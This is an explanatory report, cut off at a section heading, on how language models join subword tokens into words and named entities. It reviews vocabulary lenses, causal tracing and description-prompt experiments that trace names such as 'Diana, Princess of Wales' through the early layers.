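# How language models assemble words and names from subword tokens, traced with description prompts

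## Why must a model reassemble words and names?

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, pieces of words or symbols. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. It usually keeps common words whole but splits rare words and many names into pieces, which often mean nothing alone or mean something unrelated. The model's early layers join these pieces into an internal state that later layers can use as one word, or as one particular person or place. Researchers have studied this process closely since about 2022. In one method, they copy an internal state from the model and insert it into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe or repeat what the state contains.

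### How a tokenizer cuts up text

The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Tokens to Words* that frequent words therefore end up whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. Their example is "unhappiness", which may become "un", "h" and "appiness".

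The algorithm counts pairs without regard to meaning, so it can split words in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Its tokenizer turns "northeastern" into _n, ort, he and astern, where the underscore marks a preceding space. This splits both "north" and "east". The tokenizer turns "Hawaii" into two tokens, _Hawai and i, but turns lowercase "hawaii" into four, _ha, w, ai and i. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) notes that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. The same word can reach the model as several different token sequences, and the model needs to treat them all as that word.

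A bigger vocabulary helps only so far. Llama 3, from 2024, has about 128,000 tokens, up from Llama 2's 32,000, but the number of possible names for people, towns and products is unlimited. Phrases raise the same difficulty, even when each word is a single token. "Social security", for example, means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows about a billion ordered pairs, far too many to list in advance. Yet odd splits seem to do little harm to a model's performance, except on tests that researchers built to exploit them, so the model must be compensating for them somewhere.

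### Hidden states, attention and the MLP

The models in question are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 48 in the largest GPT-2). The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, and the vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Leaving out some scaling steps, the update is a sum:

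$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention block, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. Both blocks add their outputs to the existing hidden state, so researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A block can also remove something from the stream by adding its negative.

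Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to every available position and brings in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The MLP works on only one position at a time. When "northeastern" is split into _n, ort, he and astern, any information about the first three pieces at the position of "astern" must have come through attention. The MLP at that position can then respond to the combination. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the text into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

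### Why the last token matters

Models that write text from left to right have another constraint, since attention at each position can draw only on that position and the ones before it. The hidden state at "Space" therefore depends, at every layer, only on "Space" and the preceding text. If two documents are identical through "Space" and one continues with "Needle" and the other with "Station", the model computes the same vectors at "Space" in both. It can confidently add facts about Seattle only at "Needle" or later. The last token of a name is the first position where the model has access to all the pieces.

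Feucht and colleagues note that when a name becomes clear depends on how common it is and on cues in the context. After _The, _E and iff, a model may already have enough to identify the Eiffel Tower, without "el" or "Tower". Earlier sentences can also help. In a paragraph about sightseeing in Seattle, "Space" already strongly suggests the Space Needle. In both cases the model has only a strong guess, because the text could still turn to the Eiffel Bridge or to a space museum.

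The constraint also sets only the earliest position at which a model has access to the full name. Every later position has access to it too, so a model could in principle join the pieces one token later or at the end of the sentence. Experiments are needed to show where trained models join them.

### Detokenization and entity resolution

Detokenization is the model's internal joining of several tokens into one representation of a word or phrase. Programmers also use the term for converting a model's output tokens back into text. In this report, entity resolution means the process by which a hidden state comes to represent the particular person, place or thing that several tokens name. The two processes overlap, but a word like "Northeastern" needs its tokens joined even though it names nobody. Joining the tokens of "Michael Jordan" still leaves open whether the text is about the basketball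 player or the computer scientist. Feucht and colleagues suspect that models handle split words and names in much the same way, because traces of the original tokens fade at the last position in both cases.

Entity resolution here means turning the tokens of a single name in running text into a vector inside the model. In database work, the term means record matching, such as deciding whether "J. Smith, Leeds" and "John Smith, Leeds" describe the same customer. It also differs from coreference resolution in linguistics, which is working out whom "she" refers to in a paragraph.

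The idea grew out of two lines of research. In February 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores facts and traced much of the effect on the model's answers to the last token of the subject. That June Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the term "de-tokenization" for what early layers seemed to do in models they had trained at the AI company Anthropic. Some neurons in these models fired on the final token of a multi-token word. They saw the reverse process in late layers, which turn an internal word back into output tokens, and called the whole picture "very preliminary". In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues adopted the hypothesis and described a "pseudo-vocabulary" that early layers build. The same year Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive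 Language Models*, described how facts about a subject accumulate at its last token, a process they named subject enrichment. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that all such models work in four stages, starting with detokenization.

### What forms at the last token

Meng and colleagues applied a method they called causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, it received a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to obscure what the sentence was about. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the clean run, at a single position and layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's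 probability returned.

The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just one of hundreds of hidden states, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the MLP blocks. That token came well before the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues studied what this position holds in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. For each subject, they collected the words in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words and word fragments. They then projected a hidden state onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that were in the collection, which they called the attributes rate. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token or at the token just after the subject.

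Little of this was present in the input embeddings. A subject like "Pietro Mennea" enters the model as Piet, ro, Men and nea, and when the researchers averaged the embeddings of such pieces, the attributes rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. To find out which blocks supplied the rest, they set the output of ten consecutive MLP blocks to zero at the subject's last token. Doing this to early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%, so the larger drop appears to be at least partly due to losing what the MLPs contribute, and not only to the disruption that zeroing any ten blocks could cause in later layers.

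Geva and colleagues also ran a test on GPT-2 that bears on the choice of position. The end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, normally has access to every token of the subject. They blocked its access to all but one. When only the last token was accessible, the model usually still made the same prediction. When only the first or second-to-last token was accessible, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

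Two later papers complicate this explanation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more than the MLP for recalling facts in Alibaba's Qwen models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so their attention can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. All four again have an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by the MLP. The left-to-right constraint explains why a GPT model cannot finish assembling a name before its last token, but not why models without the constraint favour the same position. Perhaps something in the structure of names or of the training text also pushes them towards it.

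### Detokenization as a stage of inference

Lad and colleagues took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models (Pythia is an open family from 2023), deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. Across these interventions, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, but without the first layer, the model's predictions spread out over the vocabulary almost at random.

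They proposed four stages based on this pattern and some further measurements. In detokenization, the model uses nearby context to turn raw tokens into coherent entities. In feature engineering, it builds features of those entities that may be useful later, but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. Prediction ensembling begins around the middle of the network and converts these features into candidate next tokens, with many components contributing. In the last layers, residual sharpening suppresses features and candidates that are no longer needed.

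The evidence that detokenization is a distinct stage is weaker than the neat sequence of stages might suggest. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so its fragility is little evidence that the model is joining tokens there. They rely partly on earlier studies to show that joining happens. Their own evidence is that attention favours the five preceding tokens more in early layers than in later ones. We would expect this if the model were assembling words, but also if it were picking up grammar from neighbouring words. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that averages over a million tokens may hide quite different paths for particular kinds of token. People's names could well be one of those kinds.

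### The measuring problem

None of these experiments shows what the hidden state represents at each layer. Causal tracing shows that the state at "Needle" matters for the answer "Seattle", but a state that meant only "some landmark in Seattle" would pass the same test. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can detect a property such as a person's occupation, but only if researchers chose that property in advance.

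The attributes rate has the same gap. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 35 of GPT-2 include "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers", which would fit many players. At layer 25 they include "Jr", "senior", "Clarence" and "Architects". The model may not yet have identified Messier at that layer, or it may have done so in a way that the projection onto the vocabulary doesn't show. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that such projections only approximate what a hidden state encodes, especially in early layers, where the model seems to join the tokens.

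## Why do vocabulary lenses fail in the early layers?

The projection that Geva and colleagues used is a vocabulary lens, a method that turns a hidden state from any layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Lenses take little compute and often give sensible readings in later layers, but in the first few layers the readings are mostly noise.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens in a study of GPT-2. At the end of a normal run, a model multiplies its last hidden state by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token. The result is one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state $h$ from an earlier layer:

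$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U h)$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the multiplication.) The final hidden state equals $h$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets these additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

In GPT-2, the early layers usually give readings that are nonsense or simple guesses of roughly the right kind of word, and the readings improve in later layers. For a text containing "We train GPT-3, an aut", the reading was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive".

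### Names without a vocabulary entry

A toy model makes one of the problems easy to see. Suppose its hidden states have only two numbers and its vocabulary has only three words, "tower", "city" and "is". After the model reads "Space Needle", an early layer holds the state (2, 1), which we will suppose is how this model represents the Space Needle. The lens computes

$$W_U h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

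and softmax turns these logits into 72% for "tower", 27% for "city" and 1% for "is". The top word is "tower". "Space Needle" could not have come out on top, because it isn't in the vocabulary and the lens has to divide 100% among the three words that are. If the state for the Eiffel Tower is (3, 1), the top word is "tower" again, this time with 88%.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but none for a name that the tokenizer splits. Kaplan and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary words. They could not use the logit lens because a multi-token word has no vector of its own in the vocabulary to compare with a hidden state. At best, a lens returns one piece of the name or some related words, such as "hockey" and "Rangers" for Mark Messier.

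### A change of coordinates

Suppose that an early layer of the toy model stores the same information turned by 90 degrees, so that the Space Needle is (−1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The logits become −1, 2 and 1, and the top word is "city", with a probability of 71%. The state still holds all the information, since turning it back restores the original reading, but the early layer uses different coordinates from the ones $W_U$ decodes.

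nostalgebraist raised this possibility in 2020, noting that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, do exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and make the lens useless. Belrose and colleagues later measured something similar in trained models. In Pythia 12B, the statistical pattern of the hidden states (which directions vary most, and which vary together) drifts steadily from layer to layer, so layers far apart have quite different patterns. A few directions with very large values also appear partway through and dominate the rest.

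Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

They keep the model fixed and train the map to bring the lens output at each layer as close as possible to the model's final output. They judge closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

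The improvement was large in some models. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible predictions much earlier. The logit lens also consistently favoured some tokens over others in that model. Averaged over many texts, its output differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. Maps trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, but less well where the hidden states were less alike, which fits the idea of a gradual change in coordinates.

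Researchers who still use the plain logit lens often avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers because readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated.

### The next token and the current one

Both lenses estimate which token the model will predict next, so even a perfect tuned lens would not show what the model has read. After "The Space Needle", the next token could easily be "is". In the toy model, a map trained on such sentences would learn to send the Space Needle's state towards "is". Training would then make the lens more accurate but move its output further from the name.

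This problem also affects names that are a single token. "Seattle" may have its own row in $W_U$, but a lens applied at "Seattle" still gives guesses about the next word. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022, however, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top choice was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. For a name split into several tokens, such as Piet, ro, Men and nea, that would still give only the last piece, "nea".

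One way to avoid this problem is to compare hidden states with the model's input embeddings instead of $W_U$, as Kaplan and colleagues did for single-token words. Another is to insert the hidden state into a new prompt and have the model generate text about it.

### Testing a prompt against the lenses

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, compared that second approach with both lenses on four open models from 2021 to 2023: Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B (a chat model built on the original Llama), GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. The task was to work out, from a hidden state in an intermediate layer, which token the model would eventually predict. The texts came from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with 10,000 samples for fitting the tuned lens and 2,000 for evaluation. The researchers cut each text to a random length to vary the hidden state's position.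 Their tuned lens was a simplified version, fitted by linear regression to the final hidden state rather than the final probabilities.

The new method uses a target prompt of the form "tok₁→tok₁; tok₂→tok₂; …; tokₖ", with up to ten random tokens. The repeated pairs encourage the model to copy whatever is in the last position. The method replaces the hidden state in that position with the one under study, at the same layer it came from, and the model then runs its remaining layers. This token-identity prompt needs no training.

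They scored all three methods on precision@1 and surprisal. Precision@1 is the share of samples where the method's top token matches the model's final top token. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the model's final output gives to the method's top token, so it penalizes a wrong but reasonable guess less than an absurd one.

From layer 10 upwards, the token-identity prompt beat both lenses in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. The choice of random tokens made little difference in Llama 2. A simpler prompt without the repeated pairs did worse overall, so the demonstrations helped. Some of the gain over the lenses could come from extra computation, because the inserted state goes through all the remaining layers while a lens skips them.

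Every method did badly in the first ten layers. The token-identity prompt only matched the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better than both, perhaps because of its training. Moving a hidden state into another prompt is therefore not enough to fix the failure in early layers.

We should expect failures in the early layers because of how the experiment is scored. If an early state at "Needle" leads the model to copy out "Needle", that is a correct reading of the input, but it counts as an error because the model eventually predicts "is". In later layers the hidden state has largely turned into a prediction, so copying its content gives the right answer. The model also may not have computed the next token at all in the first few layers, in which case no method could find it there.

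A prompt about the input seems to help. In another experiment on GPT-J, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of a subject such as "United States" and put it in place of "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They checked whether the correct answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. In the early layers, this method consistently did better than a probe trained on the same hidden states. The two experiments differ in their texts and scoring as well as in what the prompt is about, so the comparison is suggestive rather than controlled.

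### What a failed reading leaves open

A hidden state can contain information even when the lens reading is garbled. In the toy model, the rotation changed the reading but removed nothing from the state. The tuned lens provides similar evidence in real models. It is a fixed function of the hidden state, so anything in its output that varies from one text to another must come from that state. Where the tuned lens gives a good prediction and the logit lens gives nonsense, the state contains information that the logit lens misses.

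Reading only the top few tokens also hides information about the input. nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately, because the top choices almost never looked like the input token. After readers suggested a different comparison, he found that input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. This is much too low to appear in a list of top choices, but much higher than we would expect if the model had discarded the token. One of the best-preserved tokens was "plasma", in a text where GPT-2 later had to repeat the word and did so correctly.

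In the toy example, we can calculate the hidden state exactly from the three probabilities. The lens therefore preserves all the information, but nobody could recognize "Space Needle" by looking at those probabilities.

A vocabulary lens may fail at the first layer because the model hasn't yet combined "Space" with "Needle". But the lens can also fail for other reasons, so we can't tell from a failed reading alone whether the information is absent.

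### Newer lenses

Several lenses from 2025 and 2026 deal with some of these problems. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they calculated how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden states at that position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which the lens applies before the usual unembedding step:

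$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

The matrix corrects for changing coordinates. It also widens the reading from the next token to any token the hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later. But the researchers report that readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy and largely uninterpretable. The basic version also still gives only single tokens.

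In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) changed how the calculation works backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. They report clearer readings in earlier layers, including relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens missed.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. An improvement is hard to show on GPT-2 because the logit lens was developed on it and works reasonably well there. Still, the result suggests that correcting for changing coordinates doesn't help in every model.

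*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) addresses the missing vocabulary entries with an Entity Lens that writes out whole names. The researchers feed the model the hidden state from a name's last token, along with a "task vector" trained to make the model write the name from that hidden state. Each layer has its own task vector. They tested models from the Pythia and Phi families, released between 2023 and 2024, on names in news text. Of these names, 87% had at least two tokens.

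The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly from this one hidden state. When the researchers repeated the training with random three-token sequences instead of names, the figure was only 9%, so the models must treat names differently from arbitrary strings of tokens. Although this lens is trained to recover the input and can write several tokens, it too worked best on middle layers. This makes it more likely that vocabulary lenses fail in the early layers partly because the hidden states don't yet contain the fully assembled name.

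*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the Jacobian lens and the R-lens to phrases. One of its prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", Llama 3.1 8B presumably has to represent a black hole first, and at layer 24 the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. But that token could equally begin "black coffee". Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't identify the phrase either, because "hole black" would get the same vector.

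Their Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one to produce a list of candidate phrases. It then places each candidate in a fixed, unrelated text, builds a vector for the phrase from the hidden states that follow it, and scores how closely that vector matches the hidden state under study.

The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts like the black hole one, in five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens, so the main difficulty was finding the candidates. The tests covered only a band of middle layers, and the phrases were ideas the model had to infer rather than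 names it had just read. The results therefore don't show that the method can follow a name through the early layers.

### Why a fixed list of answers is not enough

Gong and colleagues also tested Template Lens, an existing method that scores hidden states against a list of phrases prepared in advance. The list had 38,400 phrases but contained only about a quarter of the right answers, and Template Lens had an average success rate of 21.7%.

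A probe can read early hidden states without relying on $W_U$, and researchers can train it to predict what the model has read instead of what comes next. But it too can only choose from a fixed set of answers, the classes in its training data. This limit affected accuracy in the GPT-J experiment. The probe was right 74% of the time on the phase of a substance (solid, liquid or gas), where the same few answers recur, but only 18% of the time on countries' currencies and 0% on capital cities. The inserted prompt scored 51% on currencies and 62% on capital cities.

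Training the probe on more countries would not have helped much in the last case. Almost every country has a different capital, so the right answer for a new country is hardly ever one of the probe's classes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead attribute complete failures like this one to a shortage of training examples. The comparison also favoured the prompt, which had 20 tokens and a choice of target layers to produce the answer, while the probe had one guess.

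To probe for names, researchers would need to list the wrong answers as well as the right ones. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted early hidden states from the last token of "Alexander the Great" into a description prompt, the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. Few people would think to include the Great Depression as a class in a probe for ancient kings. A probe covering every possible entity would include it, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues think such a probe is unlikely to work with so many classes.

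Such a probe would also need training labels, and the obvious label for every hidden state at the end of "Alexander the Great" is Alexander. Training would then push the probe to output "Alexander" from the first layer onwards, using any available clue, and would count "Great Britain" as an error. A description prompt has no fixed list of answers, so the model can generate the name of an entity that the researchers did not expect.

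## What does a description prompt show as a name is processed?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a description prompt to follow names through a model's early layers. They gave the model a name with no other text, saved the hidden state at the name's last token after each of the first ten layers, and had the model describe each state separately. They tested two sizes of Vicuna and two of Pythia, both open model families from 2023.

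### How the experiment works

In one example, the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" is the source prompt, the text that supplies the hidden states. The model processes it normally, and the researchers save the hidden state at "Wales" after each layer.

The target prompt, which receives these vectors, is a short list of subjects and their descriptions. It starts with "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor". Next is Samsung, described at greater length as a South Korean maker of appliances and electronics, and the list ends with a bare "x".

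The insertion works as it did with the token-identity prompt. To read layer 4, the researchers overwrite the hidden state at "x" after the fourth layer with the one they saved at "Wales", and the model continues the text. For any layer $\ell$, the replacement is

$$\bar{h}_{x}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_{\text{Wales}}^{\ell}$$

where the right side comes from the source prompt and the left side belongs to the target prompt.

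Running the model on the name alone keeps out other clues, such as an earlier sentence about the royal family. Inserting the vector unchanged at the layer it came from avoids the problem of coordinates changing between layers, and it requires no training.

The three pairs set up a pattern of a subject, a colon and a description, which the model tends to continue. The researchers drew the subjects at random and took the descriptions from Wikipedia. They put "x" at the end so that the first new token comes directly from the overwritten position.

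After the replacement, the target run has no access to the words "Diana" or "Princess", so anything in the output that depends on them must have come through that one vector. The remaining layers can still add information about Wales or princesses that the model learned in training. The output therefore shows what the model can derive from the vector, which may be more than the vector contains.

The first few characters of the output also show whether the model treats the subject as complete. When it does, it starts with a colon and goes straight to the description. If the inserted state looks like the start of a longer name, the model finishes that name first. For example, one state from the end of "Will Smith" produced "sonian", then a colon and a description of a museum complex in Washington.

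### Diana, layer by layer

In Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, the states from layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom", and the state from layer 3 gave "Country in Europe". Both descriptions are of Wales and don't depend on the rest of the name.

At layer 4 the model described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort. This fits "queen" better than "Princess of Wales", but the description had changed from a country to a woman's title, so some information from "Princess" had presumably reached the last position. At layer 5 it described the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, which is closer but still covers every holder of the title. At layer 6 the model wrote "Diana, Princess of Wales", gave the years 1961 to 1997, and mentioned her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work.

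Neither prompt contains the dates or the marriage. The model learned them in training. It could have added them to the state in the first six layers of the source run, or retrieved them later while writing the description.

The name "Diana" first appeared in the description at layer 6. The state at layer 5 may already have contained a weak signal for it, alongside a stronger one for "Princess of Wales".

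### The same pattern in other names

The table shows eleven more traces from Ghandeharioun and colleagues. Each ends at the first layer where the description fits the full name.

| Name | Model | Descriptions by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Smith | Vicuna 13B | 1: the Smithsonian; 2: "Smithsonas", a rock band; 3: the actor and rapper |
| Will Smith | Pythia 12B | 1: Smith & Wesson, the gun maker; 2: an American actor |
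| Paris Hilton | Vicuna 13B | 1: a type of pasta; 2–4: Hilton Hotels; 5: a socialite and television personality |
| Queen Victoria | Vicuna 13B | 1–2: Victoria's Secret; 3: the queen |
| Dwayne Johnson | Vicuna 13B | 1–2: Johnson & Johnson; 3: the actor and wrestler |
| James Bond | Vicuna 13B | 1: a unit of measurement; 2: the fictional agent |
| Alexander the Great | Pythia 12B | 1: Great Britain; 2–3: the Wall Street crash and the Great Depression; 4: Wall Street; 5: the ancient Greek ruler |
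| George Washington | Pythia 12B | 1–2: the city of Washington; 3: the president |
| Saturday Night Live | Pythia 12B | 1–2: Live Nation, a concert promoter; 3: the television programme |
| Titanic | Pythia 12B | 1: Apple's cloud storage; 2: the ocean liner |
| Nineteen Eighty-Four | Pythia 12B | 1: Four Seasons hotels; 2: the seasons of the year; 3: a Chinese football club; 4: Orwell's novel |

The descriptions start from the end of the name and take in earlier words over the next few layers. In "Paris Hilton", this also happens inside a word. The last token is "ton", and the layer 1 description has nothing to do with Hilton. By layer 2 the description reflects the whole surname but is about the hotels, and the first name affects it only at layer 5. The odd first description of "Titanic" has a similar cause. The state at its final token, "c", led the model to write "loud", making "cloud".

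In the interactive follow-up article *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) report the same reverse order across TV shows, people and countries. They add that understanding the pattern at scale would take further work.

Descriptions start with "Smith" or "Wales" because the model has little else to describe until attention has brought in much from earlier positions. Attention has access to every earlier token from the first layer, so the architecture would allow "Diana" to arrive before "Princess". Lad and colleagues found that early layers attend more to nearby tokens, which would bring in "Princess" first.

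The number of layers doesn't simply follow the length of the name. "Saturday Night Live" took three layers in Pythia 12B, and the two-word "Paris Hilton" took five in Vicuna 13B. The examples are few and come from different models, so they show little more than this.

### Are the intermediate entities really there?

Only the target prompt requires the model to describe anything, so the table doesn't show that Pythia took Will Smith for a gun maker during the source run and then corrected itself. If the inserted state contains little more than "Smith", the model will probably continue with a well-known subject whose name starts that way. The subject depends on the model. Pythia wrote about Smith & Wesson, while Vicuna wrote about the Smithsonian. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that models assign different likelihoods to the candidate entities and weigh the context differently.

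The intermediate subjects are usually real, but "Smithsonas" doesn't seem to be. The researchers interpret it as a blend of two band names.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also judged by hand which words of a name each description reflects, and some of these judgements are debatable. For "Nineteen Eighty-Four", the state from layer 3 produced "Lions: Chinese professional football club". They identify the club as the Cangzhou Mighty Lions and conclude that the state now covers "ighty-Four". But *Four Lions* is a British film from 2010, so the model could have produced "Lions" from "Four" alone and then described it wrongly. In that case, no earlier token had made any difference by layer 3.

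The middle steps of the trace for "Alexander the Great" are also ambiguous. The layer 2 output begins "Wall Street Crash of 1929". The researchers read this as the Great Depression, which would mean that the state had incorporated "the". But the model could also have gone from "Great" to "Great Wall", and then from "Wall" to "Wall Street". The layer 4 output describes only Wall Street in New York and doesn't mention a depression. This ambiguity makes the middle steps weaker evidence for a strict word-by-word order, but it doesn't affect the first and last steps, Great Britain at layer 1 and the Greek ruler at layer 5.

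Jacobi and Niv (2025) traced the same name in *Superscopes*, and their result is harder to fit into the pattern. The model described Barack Obama at layers 4 and 5, then an ancient Greek king of Macedon at layer 6. No part of "Alexander the Great" leads naturally to Obama. He may be a likely entry in a list of famous subjects when the inserted state gives the model little information.

Jacobi and Niv then multiplied the hidden state by 3 before inserting it. The description at layer 4 changed to "Ancient Greek king", and at layer 5 to "Ancient Greek king of Macedon". They conclude that the features of Alexander were already present but too weak for the ordinary method to detect.

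Multiplying the vector by 3 strengthens everything in it equally, though, so it can't raise Alexander above Obama within the state. Transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard size, so their output stays about the same when the hidden state gets bigger, and the later layers contribute a smaller share of the total. If this explains the improvement, Obama came from those later layers, and the state from layer 4 already pointed towards a Greek king.

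The scaled version also had an advantage, because Jacobi and Niv tried a range of multipliers and looked for the most interpretable one, while the ordinary method had one attempt. Even so, a description as specific as "Ancient Greek king" is unlikely to appear by chance. The example suggests that the information has arrived by the layer that gives the first correct description, but may have arrived earlier.

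### Popular and rare names

A few examples could be unrepresentative, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran the experiment on the names of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. They compared the text generated for each name, at each of the first ten layers, with Wikipedia's short description of the entity.

They used three measures of similarity. RougeL finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $m$ words and the two texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the common version of the score is

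$$\text{RougeL} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. Rouge1 works the same way but ignores the order of the words. The third measure uses SBERT, a small separate model that turns each text into a vector, and checks how close the two vectors are. It can give credit for a paraphrase.

In both Vicuna models, the similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones. All three measures gave similar trends.

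The rise agrees with the individual traces, most of which reach the right entity between layers 2 and 6. The scores are harder to interpret, because a correct description can score lower than one copied from the prompt. Suppose Wikipedia's description of Dwayne Johnson were "American actor and professional wrestler". At layer 6 Vicuna 13B described him as "Former professional wrestler and actor", which is correct. The longest series of words the two share is "professional wrestler", so the RougeL score is 4/10, or 0.40. If the model had copied "American actor" from the Leonardo DiCaprio entry in the prompt without using the inserted state, it would have scored 4/7, or 0.57.

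Rouge1 would put these two in the right order, at 0.80 and 0.57, but it has the same weakness. If the reference for James Bond were "Fictional British secret agent", Vicuna's description at layers 3 to 5 would match it exactly and score 1. Its description at layer 9, "Subject of the 007 novels and films", would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

We therefore can't use text overlap to judge whether a particular description picks out the right person. A generic phrase can score well for the wrong actor, and a correct but unexpected phrase can score zero. Averages over 200 names are more useful, mainly for comparing layers, since every layer is tested on the same names and reference texts.

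Popular and rare names are harder to compare. A low score for a rare name could mean that the model hasn't joined the name's pieces. It could also mean that the model joined them but learned almost nothing about the person, because the name hardly ever appeared in its training text. A description prompt can't distinguish these cases, since a good description requires both the joined name and some information about the person. A repetition prompt depends much less on that information, because the model only has to write the word out again.

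### Why the scores fall after layer 5

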